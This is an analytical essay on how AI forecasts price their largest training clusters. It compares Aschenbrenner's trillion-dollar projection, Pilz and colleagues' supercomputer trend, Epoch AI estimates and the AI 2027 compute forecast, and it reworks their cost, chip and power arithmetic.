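# How AI scenarios price their largest training clusters, from $10 billion to $1 trillion

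## What a cluster price measures

AI developers have improved their models largely by using more computation to train them, which requires ever larger clusters of specialised chips. Several forecasters have projected the growth of these clusters to the end of the decade and estimated the price of the largest one. The best-known estimate is from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who projected a single cluster costing more than $1 trillion around 2030 in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) projected about $200 billion for the same year. Much of this fivefold gap comes from different growth forecasts, but some of it comes from what each price includes. Pilz and colleagues count only the computing hardware on one campus, in 2025 dollars, while Aschenbrenner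 also includes the building, cooling and power.

### The machine and its unit

A training cluster is a set of AI chips networked to train one model together, along with their servers, buildings, cooling and power supply. Training means repeatedly adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it. No single chip could finish the job in a reasonable time, so developers split it across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. The network is therefore part of the cluster, and chips in two different cities may not belong to the same cluster.

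Pilz and colleagues, who assembled a dataset of 500 systems, considered four ways to define a cluster's boundary: one building, one campus, a fixed radius of a few miles, or no distance limit as long as the chips can train a large model together. They chose the campus, mostly for practical reasons. A one-building rule misses chips linked across neighbouring buildings, a radius requires exact locations that few owners publish, and having no distance limit requires network details that companies almost never release. They concede that the campus rule has a weakness, because Google DeepMind and OpenAI have already trained large models on chips spread over several campuses.

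Clusters hold different chips, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), equal to the peak computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides the number of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on numbers stored in eight binary digits) that a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. The leading sites of mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was building its Colossus 2 site towards 1.4 million.

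### Three prices for one machine

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) estimates that the training hardware cost $800 million to buy and that the final training run cost $40 million.

The $800 million is the cluster price, the full up-front cost of buying and building a cluster, except that Cottier and colleagues left out the buildings. The $40 million is a run cost, the share of the cluster price, plus energy, charged to one training run for the time it uses the cluster. The chips could still be used for other jobs after GPT-4's training ended, so they charge the run only for the value the chips lost during it and for electricity. In their data, the purchase generally costs 10 to 100 times as much as the run; for GPT-4 the ratio is 20. Their 90% range is half to double the estimate for the purchase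 and 0.3 to 4 times the estimate for the run, so GPT-4's final run may have cost anywhere from $12 million to $160 million.

Run cost can also be defined narrowly or widely. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, note that people who quote a model's training cost often mean only the final run, without the experiments, synthetic data and abandoned models that came before it. Cottier and colleagues attribute $90 million of hardware cost to GPT-4's whole development, and they find that research staff account for 29–49% of the total development cost of the four models they studied this way. Aschenbrenner argues that run cost is the wrong number to use, because nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for three months and the developer needs it for experiments and failed runs anyway. He instead estimates the cost of building GPT-4's cluster, which he puts at roughly $500 million.

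A cluster's annual cost is its price spread over its useful life (the number of years the owner assumes the equipment will stay worth running), plus each year's electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes. Epoch AI estimates this at about $8.5 billion for a site whose computing equipment can draw one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. It separately estimates that such a site costs about $44 billion to build. A training run that used the whole site for 100 days would account for about $2.3 billion of the annual cost. The two estimates use different inputs, so the proportions are rough, but a news report could accurately give any of the three figures as the cost of the same cluster.

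On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, people bet on whether a frontier-class model training run with more than $1 billion in total compute cost will be announced before the end of 2026. That threshold applies to the cost of the run, not the price of the cluster. At GPT-4's ratio of cluster price to run cost, a $1 billion run would mean a $20 billion cluster.

### Four ways to reach a cluster price

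The most direct way is to count chips:

*cluster price = number of chips × price per chip × overhead*

The overhead covers the other hardware in the data center. Pilz and colleagues multiply the list price of the chips by 1.64 for the rest of the server, by 1.23 for the network between servers, and by 0.85 for the discount that large buyers negotiate. Each dollar of chips becomes about $1.71 of installed hardware, so $3 billion of chips at list price makes a $5.1 billion cluster, not counting construction. Sellers keep wholesale prices private, and Pilz and colleagues expect the true cost to be within a factor of three of their estimate 90% of the time.

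Outsiders often know more about a site's electricity than about its chips, which suggests another calculation:

*cluster price = gigawatts × dollars per gigawatt*

Epoch AI measures cooling equipment in satellite images, estimates power capacity from it, and uses that to calculate the capital cost. The $44 billion per gigawatt consists of $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for electrical and mechanical equipment, the building, labour and land. This price is per gigawatt of IT power, the power the computing equipment can draw. Facility power also includes cooling and other overheads and is about 1.3 times higher, so a gigawatt of it costs less, typically nearer $30 billion. If a company announces a 5 GW campus without specifying which it means, the implied cost is $220 billion for IT power or $150 billion for facility power.

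Some forecasters begin with the model they expect and work back to the machine. The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the unit of speed is FLOP/s, the number of them done per second:

*chips needed = target FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds of training)*

Utilization here means model FLOP utilization (MFU), the share of a cluster's peak FLOP/s that does useful training arithmetic. Chips lose much of the rest waiting for data and for one another. Pilz and colleagues assume 40%. At that utilization, a developer needs about 290,000 H100s, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, to complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in 100 days. xAI's first Colossus cluster, the largest in the dataset in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and cost an estimated $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip with servers and network included. At that price,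 290,000 chips cost about $10 billion.

Halving the training time doubles the cluster price but barely changes the run cost, since the developer uses twice the chips for half as long. The method also gives only the smallest cluster that could complete the run, and companies build far larger ones. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025, the largest industry clusters had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required.

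It is also possible to skip the engineering and extend a trend:

*future price = past price × (growth multiplier)^years*

The growth multiplier is the factor by which a forecaster assumes a quantity will rise each year. Forecasters often state it in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten; 0.5 OOM per year is about 3.2 times per year. Cottier and colleagues found that the purchase price of the hardware used to train leading models grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, while Pilz and colleagues found a factor of 1.9 for leading clusters. This difference compounds quickly: starting from $1 billion, the first rate gives $98 billion after five years and the second gives $25 billion.

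The trend also has to be in dollars. Price-performance, measured in FLOP/s per dollar, improves over time, so computing power grows faster than spending. A forecaster who starts from a trend in FLOP/s has to divide out that improvement to get the trend in spending.

### What goes into the total

The price of Colossus varies by billions of dollars depending on what it includes. The $7 billion figure covers chips, servers and network. Cottier and colleagues attribute about 19% of a cluster's hardware cost to the network between servers, so leaving it out would lower the price to $5.7 billion. Pilz and colleagues leave out the data center but cite a construction estimate of $11.7 million per megawatt, which would add $3.5 billion at the 300 megawatts they estimate for Colossus.

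Cluster prices usually exclude power plants, since most estimates assume that the site buys electricity from the grid. According to an Epoch AI estimate in Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*, a gas plant large enough for a one-gigawatt data center costs about $3.5 billion. At that rate, a plant for Colossus would cost about $1 billion. Colossus therefore costs $5.7 billion or $11.6 billion, depending on what the price includes. These figures use average rates, not xAI's actual spending, but they differ by a factor of two, which is about as much as cluster prices grow in a year.

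A cluster price should not include research staff, although they are a large part of the cost of developing a model. Cluster prices rarely include interest on loans, and Cottier and colleagues ignore it. Inflation matters more in longer-range forecasts. Pilz and colleagues convert everything to January 2025 dollars. At 3% annual inflation, a cluster priced at $1 trillion in 2030 would cost about $860 billion in those dollars.

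### A trillion dollars on Manifold

Manifold's *$1T AI training cluster before 2031?* lets people bet on Aschenbrenner's projection. Under the rules set by its author, who posts as Tossup, the trillion includes computers and data center infrastructure such as the building, cooling and networking, but not the power plant. It is measured in nominal dollars, after reasonable depreciation. The computers must be networked together and training one model, though they need not synchronise the model's weights at every step.

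Each of these choices affects how easily a cluster reaches a given price. Aschenbrenner expects his trillion-dollar cluster to need 100 gigawatts, and thinks the gas plants for that would cost about $100 billion. At the rate in Asterisk, they would cost $350 billion. He counts power among the cluster's costs, so on this point the bet is harder to win than his forecast is to meet.

Depreciation also makes a cluster's price harder to interpret. Suppose a company spends $200 billion, $300 billion and $500 billion on a cluster in successive years. If all of it loses 28% of its value each year, the rate Cottier and colleagues use for chips, the cluster is worth about $820 billion when the last purchase arrives, although the company has paid $1 trillion.

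The rule on location has a strong effect in the opposite direction. A trader asked whether Google's chips would count if Google had spent $1 trillion on all of them and trained across sites. Tossup replied that a trillion dollars' worth of computers would count if they were networked and training one model. They would not count under the campus rule of Pilz and colleagues. Such training is at least conceivable. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI works through an example of a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt single sites first.

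Traders have put the chance of a trillion-dollar cluster at 58% and, at another time, 65%. A companion question, Manifold's *100GW AI training run before 2031?*, stood at 37%, although Aschenbrenner's table puts the two milestones in the same row. Only a couple of dozen people traded on either question, so the odds are weak evidence about 2030. The gap between them still makes sense, because a trillion dollars buys about 23 gigawatts at $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power. A cluster could therefore reach $1 trillion long before it reached 100 gigawatts.

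### One cluster, one company, the world

Some larger figures do not describe a cluster in any of these senses. Microsoft's Fairwater, the most expensive single site that Epoch AI was tracking in late 2025, should cost more than $100 billion when complete. OpenAI's Stargate has an estimated cumulative investment of more than $400 billion for about seven gigawatts of planned capacity (Quartz, 2026), but it covers several sites.

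A company's whole fleet is also different from a single cluster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's usage at about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, nearly all of it rented and split about evenly between research and serving customers. The roughly $50 billion that OpenAI committed to spend on compute in 2026 is mostly rent, so it is closer to an annual cost than to the price of a cluster.

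World spending is larger still. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's fleet at 10–15% of the AI computing power in operation worldwide, and capital spending on AI chips and data centers at nearly $1 trillion a year in 2026. By the October count in Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion that year, though their budgets also cover ordinary cloud servers and, at Amazon, warehouses. At the 2026 rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would take all of the world's AI investment for about a year.

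## The Situational Awareness table: from $500 million to $1 trillion

Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster is the last row of a five-row table in *Situational Awareness*. He starts from the cluster that trained GPT-4, assumes the largest cluster grows by half an order of magnitude a year, and estimates its size, cost and power draw for every second year until 2030. He calls these rough back-of-the-envelope calculations. His notes under the table give most of the inputs, so readers can redo the calculations.

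### The five rows

| Year | Growth since GPT-4 | Size (H100e) | Cost | Power | Aschenbrenner's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-4 cluster | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 average homes |
| 2024 | +1 OOM | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | +2 OOMs | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | the Hoover Dam or a large reactor |
| 2028 | +3 OOMs | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | a small or medium US state |
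| 2030 | +4 OOMs | 100 million | $1 trillion or more | 100 GW | over 20% of US electricity production |

The table starts in 2022, the year GPT-4 finished training. Cluster size grows by half an order of magnitude a year, so each two-year step is a tenfold increase.

The growth rate comes from the opening chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, where Aschenbrenner bases it on about fifteen years of growth in the computation used to train leading systems. The Epoch AI estimates he cites imply that GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-2 did four years earlier, a faster rate of nearly an order of magnitude a year. He treats part of that jump as a one-off, because OpenAI went from a small experiment to a whole data center between GPT-2 and GPT-3, so he uses the slower long-run rate.

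That rate describes the FLOP in a training run, but the table applies it to the size of the cluster. Clusters can grow more slowly than FLOP if developers also train for longer. Cottier and colleagues use 1.2 times a year for the growth of training times. If that continued to 2030, clusters would need to grow only 2.6 times a year to keep up with the trend in computation, and the figure in the last row would be about 23 million H100e. It probably can't continue that long, because a run that took three months in 2022 would take over a year by 2030. The table therefore needs a correction, but a smaller one than this. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* gives a range of 20 million to 400 million H100e for that year, which includes both 23 million and the table's 100 million.

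Every power figure in the table assumes 1 kilowatt per H100e. An H100 draws 700 watts, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates 1,400 watts once cooling, networking and storage are included. Aschenbrenner expects some gains in efficiency and settles on 1,000. This is too low for the 2022 row, because the A100 chips that trained GPT-4 were less efficient. *Report on frontier model training*, a forum post from 2023, lists 500 watts for each A100, so 25,000 of them could draw 12.5 MW before any cooling. In the 2030 row, 100 GW running all year would use 876 terawatt-hours, compared with annual US electricity production of about 4,250.

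Only the first and last cost entries in the table are specific numbers. Aschenbrenner was a little more definite about 2028 in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel from the day the essay came out. He put the 10 GW cluster at "a couple of hundred billion" dollars.

### Two routes to $500 million

Aschenbrenner relies on public estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, the Nvidia generation before the H100. He prices that cluster in two ways. One uses rent, at $1 per A100 per hour:

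*25,000 A100s × 8,760 hours × $1 = $219 million a year*

Two years of this cost $438 million and three years cost $657 million, which he rounds to roughly $500 million. The other way converts the A100s into H100s. He takes an H100 to be worth two to three A100s, so 25,000 A100s become something like 10,000 H100e. At $25,000 a chip, with chips making up half the cost of a cluster:

*10,000 H100e × $25,000 ÷ 0.5 = $500 million*

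The assumption that chips make up half the cost comes from an analysis of the total cost of owning a large cluster. In that analysis, the H100s account for about 40% and Nvidia's networking equipment for another 13%. Leaving out the cost of capital raises the chips' share to about 50%. Using 40% would have made the base $625 million.

Both routes include more than the cost of construction. Rent also covers the provider's electricity, staff and profit, and Aschenbrenner counts power and maintenance personnel in the half that isn't chips. The $500 million is therefore closer to the cost of having the cluster for two or three years than to the cost of building it.

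The conversion to H100e is also generous. At 16-bit precision, an A100 peaks at 312 trillion FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) gives the H100 about 990 trillion, or 3.2 times as much. By peak performance, GPT-4's cluster was about 7,900 H100e, and ten thousand times that is 79 million.

Aschenbrenner's price per chip errs in the opposite direction. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million, well above his $500 million. They list an A100 at $15,000 in 2020. A complete server costs 1.66 times as much per chip, and networking between servers adds a further 23%, so 25,000 chips cost about $770 million. At the 2022 price of $12,500, the total is about $640 million. A cost of $500 million is within their margin of error, but a buyer who paid list prices in 2020–2022 would have spent more.

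### The $100 million version

When Aschenbrenner wrote, people usually quoted $100 million as the cost of training GPT-4, roughly the rent on the chips for three months. At his own rate of $1 an hour per chip, renting 25,000 A100s for 90 days would cost only $54 million. *Report on frontier model training* gives about $60 million. Aschenbrenner objects to these figures because nobody can rent one of the largest clusters for only three months.

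Patel asked him, "Can't you?" He talked about how much revenue a cluster costing hundreds of billions would need, which doesn't answer the question. *Report on frontier model training* gives a better answer: the low hourly prices that analysts use come with commitments of several years, about as long as the hardware stays useful, so the contract is more like a mortgage than a rental. The post also puts GPT-4 at half a billion dollars, based partly on a leaked projection that OpenAI would spend $416 million on computing and data in 2022. *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Dylan Patel and Wong, 2023) likewise treats training as a capital expense, and it expected several companies to train models on supercomputers worth over $100 billion.

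A reader of the forum post objected with a hypothetical example in which OpenAI bought 25,000 A100s for $375 million and used them for 18 months: six for testing, three for training and nine for serving customers. In that case, the reader argued, only half the price, about $188 million, should count toward GPT-4's development. The post's author conceded that this was the accounting choice they were least sure of, and replied that the chips' resale value is hard to estimate because it depends on whether AI becomes profitable.

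The table gives the price of the cluster, which doesn't depend on what OpenAI does with it after the training run. The objection is a good one for estimates of what GPT-4 cost.

### From $5 trillion to $1 trillion

The 2030 cluster is ten thousand times the size of GPT-4's, which cost $500 million. At the same cost per H100e, it would cost $5 trillion. The table's total of $1 trillion therefore implies that the all-in cost per H100e falls from $50,000 in 2022 to $10,000 in 2030.

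Aschenbrenner closes this gap in one sentence. Something like a 35% yearly improvement in FLOP per dollar, he writes, would give the $1 trillion. He doesn't say when the improvement starts. Starting in 2024, when he published, there are six years of it:

*$5 trillion ÷ 1.35⁶ = $5 trillion ÷ 6.05 = $0.83 trillion*

Starting in 2022, the date of the first row, there are eight:

*$5 trillion ÷ 1.35⁸ = $5 trillion ÷ 11.0 = $0.45 trillion*

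Neither is exactly $1 trillion. A fivefold fall in price needs 31% a year over six years, or 22% over eight. The 35% looks like a round number that he picked because it lands in the right area, and six years of it do. The two starting years also give different answers for the rows in between:

| Year | Constant prices | 35% a year from 2024 | 35% a year from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
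| 2024 | $5 billion | $5 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 2026 | $50 billion | $27 billion | $15 billion |
| 2028 | $500 billion | $150 billion | $83 billion |
| 2030 | $5 trillion | $830 billion | $450 billion |

Counting gains from 2024 reproduces Aschenbrenner's cost column, if $830 billion is rounded up to $1 trillion. Counting them from 2022 gives $83 billion for 2028, where his table has hundreds of billions, and less than half of his figure for 2030.

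The chip price in the base, $25,000 for an H100, also suggests a base year of 2024. GPT-4 finished training a month before the date that Cottier and colleagues give for the H100's release, so OpenAI could not have bought H100s for it. Epoch AI's later price data uses $30,000 for an H100 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. A price of $25,000 therefore dates from 2024 at the earliest, and the $500 million is roughly what GPT-4's computing power would have cost when Aschenbrenner was writing. That figure already includes any improvement from the A100 to the H100, so adding eight years of gains would count that improvement twice.

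A calculation that starts in 2022 should use what the A100s cost. Starting from Cottier and colleagues' $800 million, the 2030 cluster costs $8 trillion at constant prices and $0.73 trillion after eight years of 35% annual gains in performance per dollar, fairly close to the $0.83 trillion from the 2024 start. The $0.45 trillion figure pairs a 2024 price with a 2022 date, so I'd set it aside.

### How fast the price can fall

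Aschenbrenner's notes give more reasons to expect a figure below 35% than above it. Chip designers have already specialised their products for AI and moved to 8-bit and even 4-bit arithmetic, which he regards as one-time gains. Moore's Law, the long-run shrinking of transistors, has slowed. Memory and the links between chips improve more slowly than the chips themselves. Buyers may bid up prices if chips become scarce. Data centers may also get more expensive, because developers have so far used power plants that others paid off long ago and will now have to pay for new ones up front.

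On the other side, his main reason is that competition may squeeze Nvidia's profit margins. He thought this was already happening with the B100, the H100's successor, which he expected to offer about 1.5 times the computing power per dollar because Nvidia wanted to crush its rivals. Epoch AI's later data show these gains running at about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, faster than he assumed.

He also cites Epoch AI data showing that FLOP per dollar for top machine-learning chips rose less than tenfold over the previous decade, and he expects the pace to slow. This seems inconsistent with the 35% annual rate, which would produce a twentyfold rise in ten years. A tenfold rise in a decade is 26% a year, and six years at that rate would leave the 2030 cluster at $1.25 trillion.

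This may be partly because there were two trends to choose from. *Trends in GPU price performance* reports that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.95 years for the top graphics chips, or about tenfold a decade, but every 2.07 years for the models that machine-learning researchers typically use, which is 40% a year. *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates 38% a year for machine-learning chips, with a range of 26% to 51%. So 35% was reasonable on the evidence in 2024, and the remark about the past decade describes the top graphics chips. Over six years, growth of 26% a year would put the 2030 cluster at $1.25 trillion, and growth of 51% would put it at about $420 billion. Both studies rely mainly on 32-bit performance, which leaves out most of the gains from lower precision.

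His estimates for individual chips give another result. He estimates that the H100 provides no more than 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar as the A100, and that the B100 improves on the H100 by about the same factor. One such improvement every two years is 22% a year. Four of them between 2022 and 2030 would multiply computing power per dollar by 5.1, reducing $5 trillion to almost exactly $1 trillion. Three of them from 2024 would reduce it to $1.5 trillion.

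The weakest step in all of these sums is that they apply the improvement to the whole cluster, even though a better chip doesn't make the building cheaper. In the cost analysis that Aschenbrenner uses, Nvidia's chips and networking make up a bit over 60% of the total, excluding the cost of capital. If only that part gets 35% cheaper per H100e each year from 2024, and the other 40% stays at $20,000 per H100e, the 2030 cluster costs about $2.5 trillion. That is too high if chips come to need less power for the same work, since each H100e then needs less cooling and less building. But the table holds power at 1 kW per H100e through 2030, so it doesn't include that saving.

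Aschenbrenner writes that it would be "very much within error bars" if $1 trillion bought +4.5 OOMs over GPT-4 instead of +4. The cluster would then have 316 million H100e at about $3,200 each, which would require price-performance to improve 58% a year from 2024. At that price, the original 100 million H100e would cost about $316 billion. He gives no matching case for a more expensive cluster, but an error of the same size in that direction would raise the cost of 100 million H100e to $3.2 trillion.

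### What he expects the money to buy

Aschenbrenner thinks a cluster costing about $100 billion or less will probably be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. The trillion-dollar cluster is for training and running superintelligence, or for AGI if that proves harder than he expects.

In the interview with Patel, Aschenbrenner named the 10 GW range as his best guess for AGI. That is the table's 2028 row, and he put the cost at a couple of hundred billion dollars. The two statements differ by a factor of about two, which is small for this table. With gains counted from 2024, an H100e costs about $15,000 in 2028, so $100 billion buys 6.6 million of them, two-thirds of that year's cluster. He is more careful about dates in the opening chapter than in the table, calling a cluster in the tens of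 billions very likely by the end of 2027 and one of $100 billion or more plausible.

He also has a reason for ending the table at $1 trillion. An addendum to the opening chapter describes clusters of $100 billion to $1 trillion as basically the feasible limit, both for what large companies can afford and as a share of the economy. After that, he expects spending to grow only about as fast as GDP, at 2% a year. So by his account, the trend behind the 2030 row stops holding at about the point where the table ends.

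### The other table

*Situational Awareness* has a second table with the same years and some of the same numbers, which covers AI investment by the whole world:

| Year | Investment per year | AI chips shipped (H100e) | Power, as a share of US electricity | Share of TSMC's leading-edge output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 5–10 million | 1–2% | 5–10% |
| 2026 | $500 billion | tens of millions | 5% | 25% |
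| 2028 | $2 trillion | 100 million | 20% | 100% |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | many hundreds of millions | 100% | four times current capacity |

The last column compares AI's chip needs with the 2024 capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips. In the table, world AI investment doubles each year, while the largest cluster's computing power roughly triples. The cluster's price therefore rises from about 3% of a year's investment in 2024 to an eighth in 2030. Aschenbrenner expects a few leading labs to end up with a larger share of the chips.

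Aschenbrenner expects total AI investment to reach $1 trillion a year by 2027, and a single cluster to cost that much around 2030. He told Patel that the world was on track for the first and that the second would "take a bit more acceleration". The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) conflates the two forecasts. In its account, he expects AGI to need a trillion dollars a year and at least 20% of US electricity, which it compares with the roughly $100 billion a year of OpenAI's Stargate project. But he forecast the electricity figure for the 2030 cluster and the yearly trillion for worldwide investment, and he put the cost of AGI at a one-time $100 billion.

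The annual forecast has so far been too low. Epoch AI's estimate of nearly $1 trillion for 2026 is about twice the table's figure for that year.

The world table implies a lower price than the $50,000 per H100e used in the cluster table. For 2024, it lists $150 billion of spending and 5–10 million H100e, or $15,000 to $30,000 each, including buildings and power. Some of the difference comes from companies such as Google, which get their own chips at close to the cost of making them, and from newer Nvidia chips that offer more computing power per dollar than the H100. A developer building a 2024 cluster could have bought those cheaper chips too. If $15,000 to $30,000 is the right starting price, six years of 35% annual gains bring the cost of the 2030 cluster to between $250 billion and $500 billion.

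## AI 2027 and the Epoch AI supercomputer trend

Aschenbrenner prices the 2030 cluster by scaling up the one that trained GPT-4. Two projections from April 2025 use other methods. The compute forecast behind the *AI 2027* scenario starts with how many AI chips the world can make and estimates how many of them a single company trains on. Pilz and colleagues fit a trend to clusters that companies and governments have already built. Neither projects a trillion-dollar cluster, although *AI 2027* gives a $1 trillion figure for something else.

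### From the world's chips to one training run

*AI 2027* is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research and develops superintelligence by the end of 2027. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, estimates how much computing power OpenBrain would have. His figures for the whole world come first:

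| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip output, in H100-sized chips | 3M | 5.5M | 9M | 16M | 25M |
| Performance for the same chip area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Output in H100e | 2M | 5M | 11M | 25M | 60M |
| H100e in use at the end of the year | 4M | 8.5M | 18M | 40M | 100M |
| Price per H100e | $50,000 | $40,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
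| World spending on AI data centers | $110B | $270B | $400B | $600B | $1T |

The third row is the first multiplied by the second. The fourth adds each year's output to the existing stock and drops old chips, which Dean assumes last about four years.

Chip output grows about 1.65-fold a year. Dean doesn't expect silicon wafers to limit it before 2028, since AI chips took up only about 3% of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2023. He expects the limits to be high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and the packaging that joins the two. He thinks manufacturers can double their capacity for both every year, but he divides that growth by 1.2 because each generation is harder to make.

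AI 2027's compute forecast assumes that chip performance for the same area of silicon grows by a factor of 1.35 a year, a historical trend taken from Epoch AI and checked against Nvidia's plans. It expected the Rubin chip, due in late 2026, to have six times the H100's performance on 2.4 times the silicon, or 2.5 times the performance for the same area over three years. Combined with growth in chip production, this makes the world's stock of AI compute grow by a factor of 2.25 a year.

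Dean models the leading company on OpenAI, which he estimates had about 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024, roughly 5% of the world's stock. He expects the leader's share to grow about 1.5 times a year and reach 15–20% by the end of 2027, as fast-growing revenue lets the top AI companies outbid everyone else. The leader's computing power would then grow 3.4 times a year, or about fortyfold in three years.

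The last step is the part of the company's chips that it uses for training runs. Dean puts this at about 40% until 2027, when it falls to 20% because OpenBrain moves chips to research experiments and to generating training data. Multiplying the three numbers gives the size of each run:

| Model | Training period | World H100e | Company's share | Share used for training | H100e on the run | Training FLOP |
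|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 – May 2025 | 10M | 6% | 40% | 240,000 | 10²⁷ |
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 – Feb 2026 | 18M | 9% | 40% | 650,000 | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 – Mar 2027 | 38M | 14% | 36% | 1.9M | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Agent-3 | Mar – Aug 2027 | 60M | 16% | 24% | 2.3M | 10²⁸ more |
| Agent-4 | Aug – Dec 2027 | 80M | 18% | 20% | 2.9M | 10²⁸ more |

The H100e-per-run column is calculated from Dean's other columns and agrees with his FLOP figures. A cluster of 1.9 million H100e running for eleven months could do at most 5.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, so Agent-2's total implies 36% utilization, which is between the 30% and 40% that Dean uses in different parts of the forecast.

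### What the price per H100e includes

Dean labels the price row "total cost of ownership", which usually includes several years of electricity and upkeep, but he defines it more narrowly in his footnotes. The price includes all the computing hardware, such as servers and networking, and excludes cooling, power equipment and the links between buildings. The spending row also includes data center infrastructure.

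The arithmetic supports this reading. In 2026, 25 million H100e at $20,000 each cost $500 billion, and the table lists $600 billion of spending. In 2027, 60 million at $15,000 each cost $900 billion, and the table lists $1 trillion. The remaining $100 billion each year has to cover the buildings, cooling and power equipment.

The $100 billion for infrastructure is too little for 2027. Dean estimates that new chips that year will need 550 watts per H100e, so 60 million H100e would need 33 gigawatts, and $100 billion would be about $3 billion per gigawatt. Pilz and colleagues use $10 billion per gigawatt, which would bring infrastructure to $330 billion and world spending to about $1.2 trillion.

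Dean's prices for 2024 are close to what large buyers seem to have paid. He divides the research firm Omdia's estimate of each company's server spending by the number of H100e he thinks the company acquired. This works out to $36,000 to $39,000 per H100e for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI, and about $22,000 for Google, which designs its own chips. The large drop to $25,000 in 2025 comes from Nvidia's next generation of chips. Dean expected the B200 to cost 1.3 times as much as an H100 and deliver 2.5 times the performance, or 1.9 times the computing power per dollar. Over the full decline from $50,000 to $15,000, price-performance improves by 35% a year, the rate Aschenbrenner assumed.

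### Agent-2's hardware

Agent-2 is the last model in the table that OpenBrain trains from scratch, so it is the best one to price:

*38 million H100e × 14% × 36% ≈ 1.9 million H100e*

*1.9 million H100e × $20,000 ≈ $38 billion*

This estimate is slightly low, because about 30% of the company's chips would date from before 2026 and have cost more. It also covers only the hardware. At 700 watts per H100e, Dean's figure for 2026, the chips need 1.3 gigawatts. At the $10 billion per gigawatt that Pilz and colleagues use, this would add $13 billion and bring the cluster price to about $52 billion.

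The run cost is much smaller because training takes about one year of the chips' four-year life. The run's share of the hardware is a quarter of $38 billion, or roughly $9.6 billion before electricity and buildings. Dean's estimates of OpenBrain's total compute costs for 2026 offer a check on this. They are $30 billion in one table and $40 billion in another, and 36% of those is $11–14 billion. That should be higher than $9.6 billion, since the company mostly rents its chips and rent covers more than the hardware.

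It is less clear whether the $38 billion buys a single cluster. Dean assigns 40% of the company's 2026 training compute to pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and 60% to post-training, which teaches it to reason and carry out tasks. If OpenBrain runs both stages at once on separate machines, the pre-training cluster has about 770,000 H100e and $15 billion of hardware. If it uses all its training chips for each stage in turn, the full 1.9 million may need to be on one network. Dean thought OpenAI's chips in 2024 were too scattered among suppliers for a training run on much more than 100,000 H100s, though he allowed that developers might spread a run over two or three data centers.

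### The company's costs and the world's

The $1 trillion in *AI 2027* is worldwide spending on AI data centers in 2027. It covers new equipment, including 60 million H100e. OpenBrain spends $100 billion on compute that year, mostly to rent an average of about 11 million H100e. Buying every chip the company uses at the end of 2027, for training and everything else, would cost $225–300 billion at that year's price of $15,000 per H100e.

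Dean's text contains a small mistake about how fast the company's spending grows. He divides the 3.4-fold annual growth in its computing power by a 1.5-fold improvement in FLOP per dollar and reports 2.4-fold annual growth in spending, but the result should be 2.3. A footnote explains the difference. He expects price-performance to improve by a factor of about 1.5 a year at first but only 1.2 in 2027, when competition for chips pushes prices up. The average is 1.4, and 3.4 divided by 1.4 is 2.4.

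The choice between the two matters after a few years. From the company's $6 billion in 2024, dividing by 1.5 gives $70 billion in 2027, and dividing by 1.4 gives $86 billion. Dean's table reaches $100 billion because he expects spending to grow faster than average in the first year or two.

### How the forecast has held up

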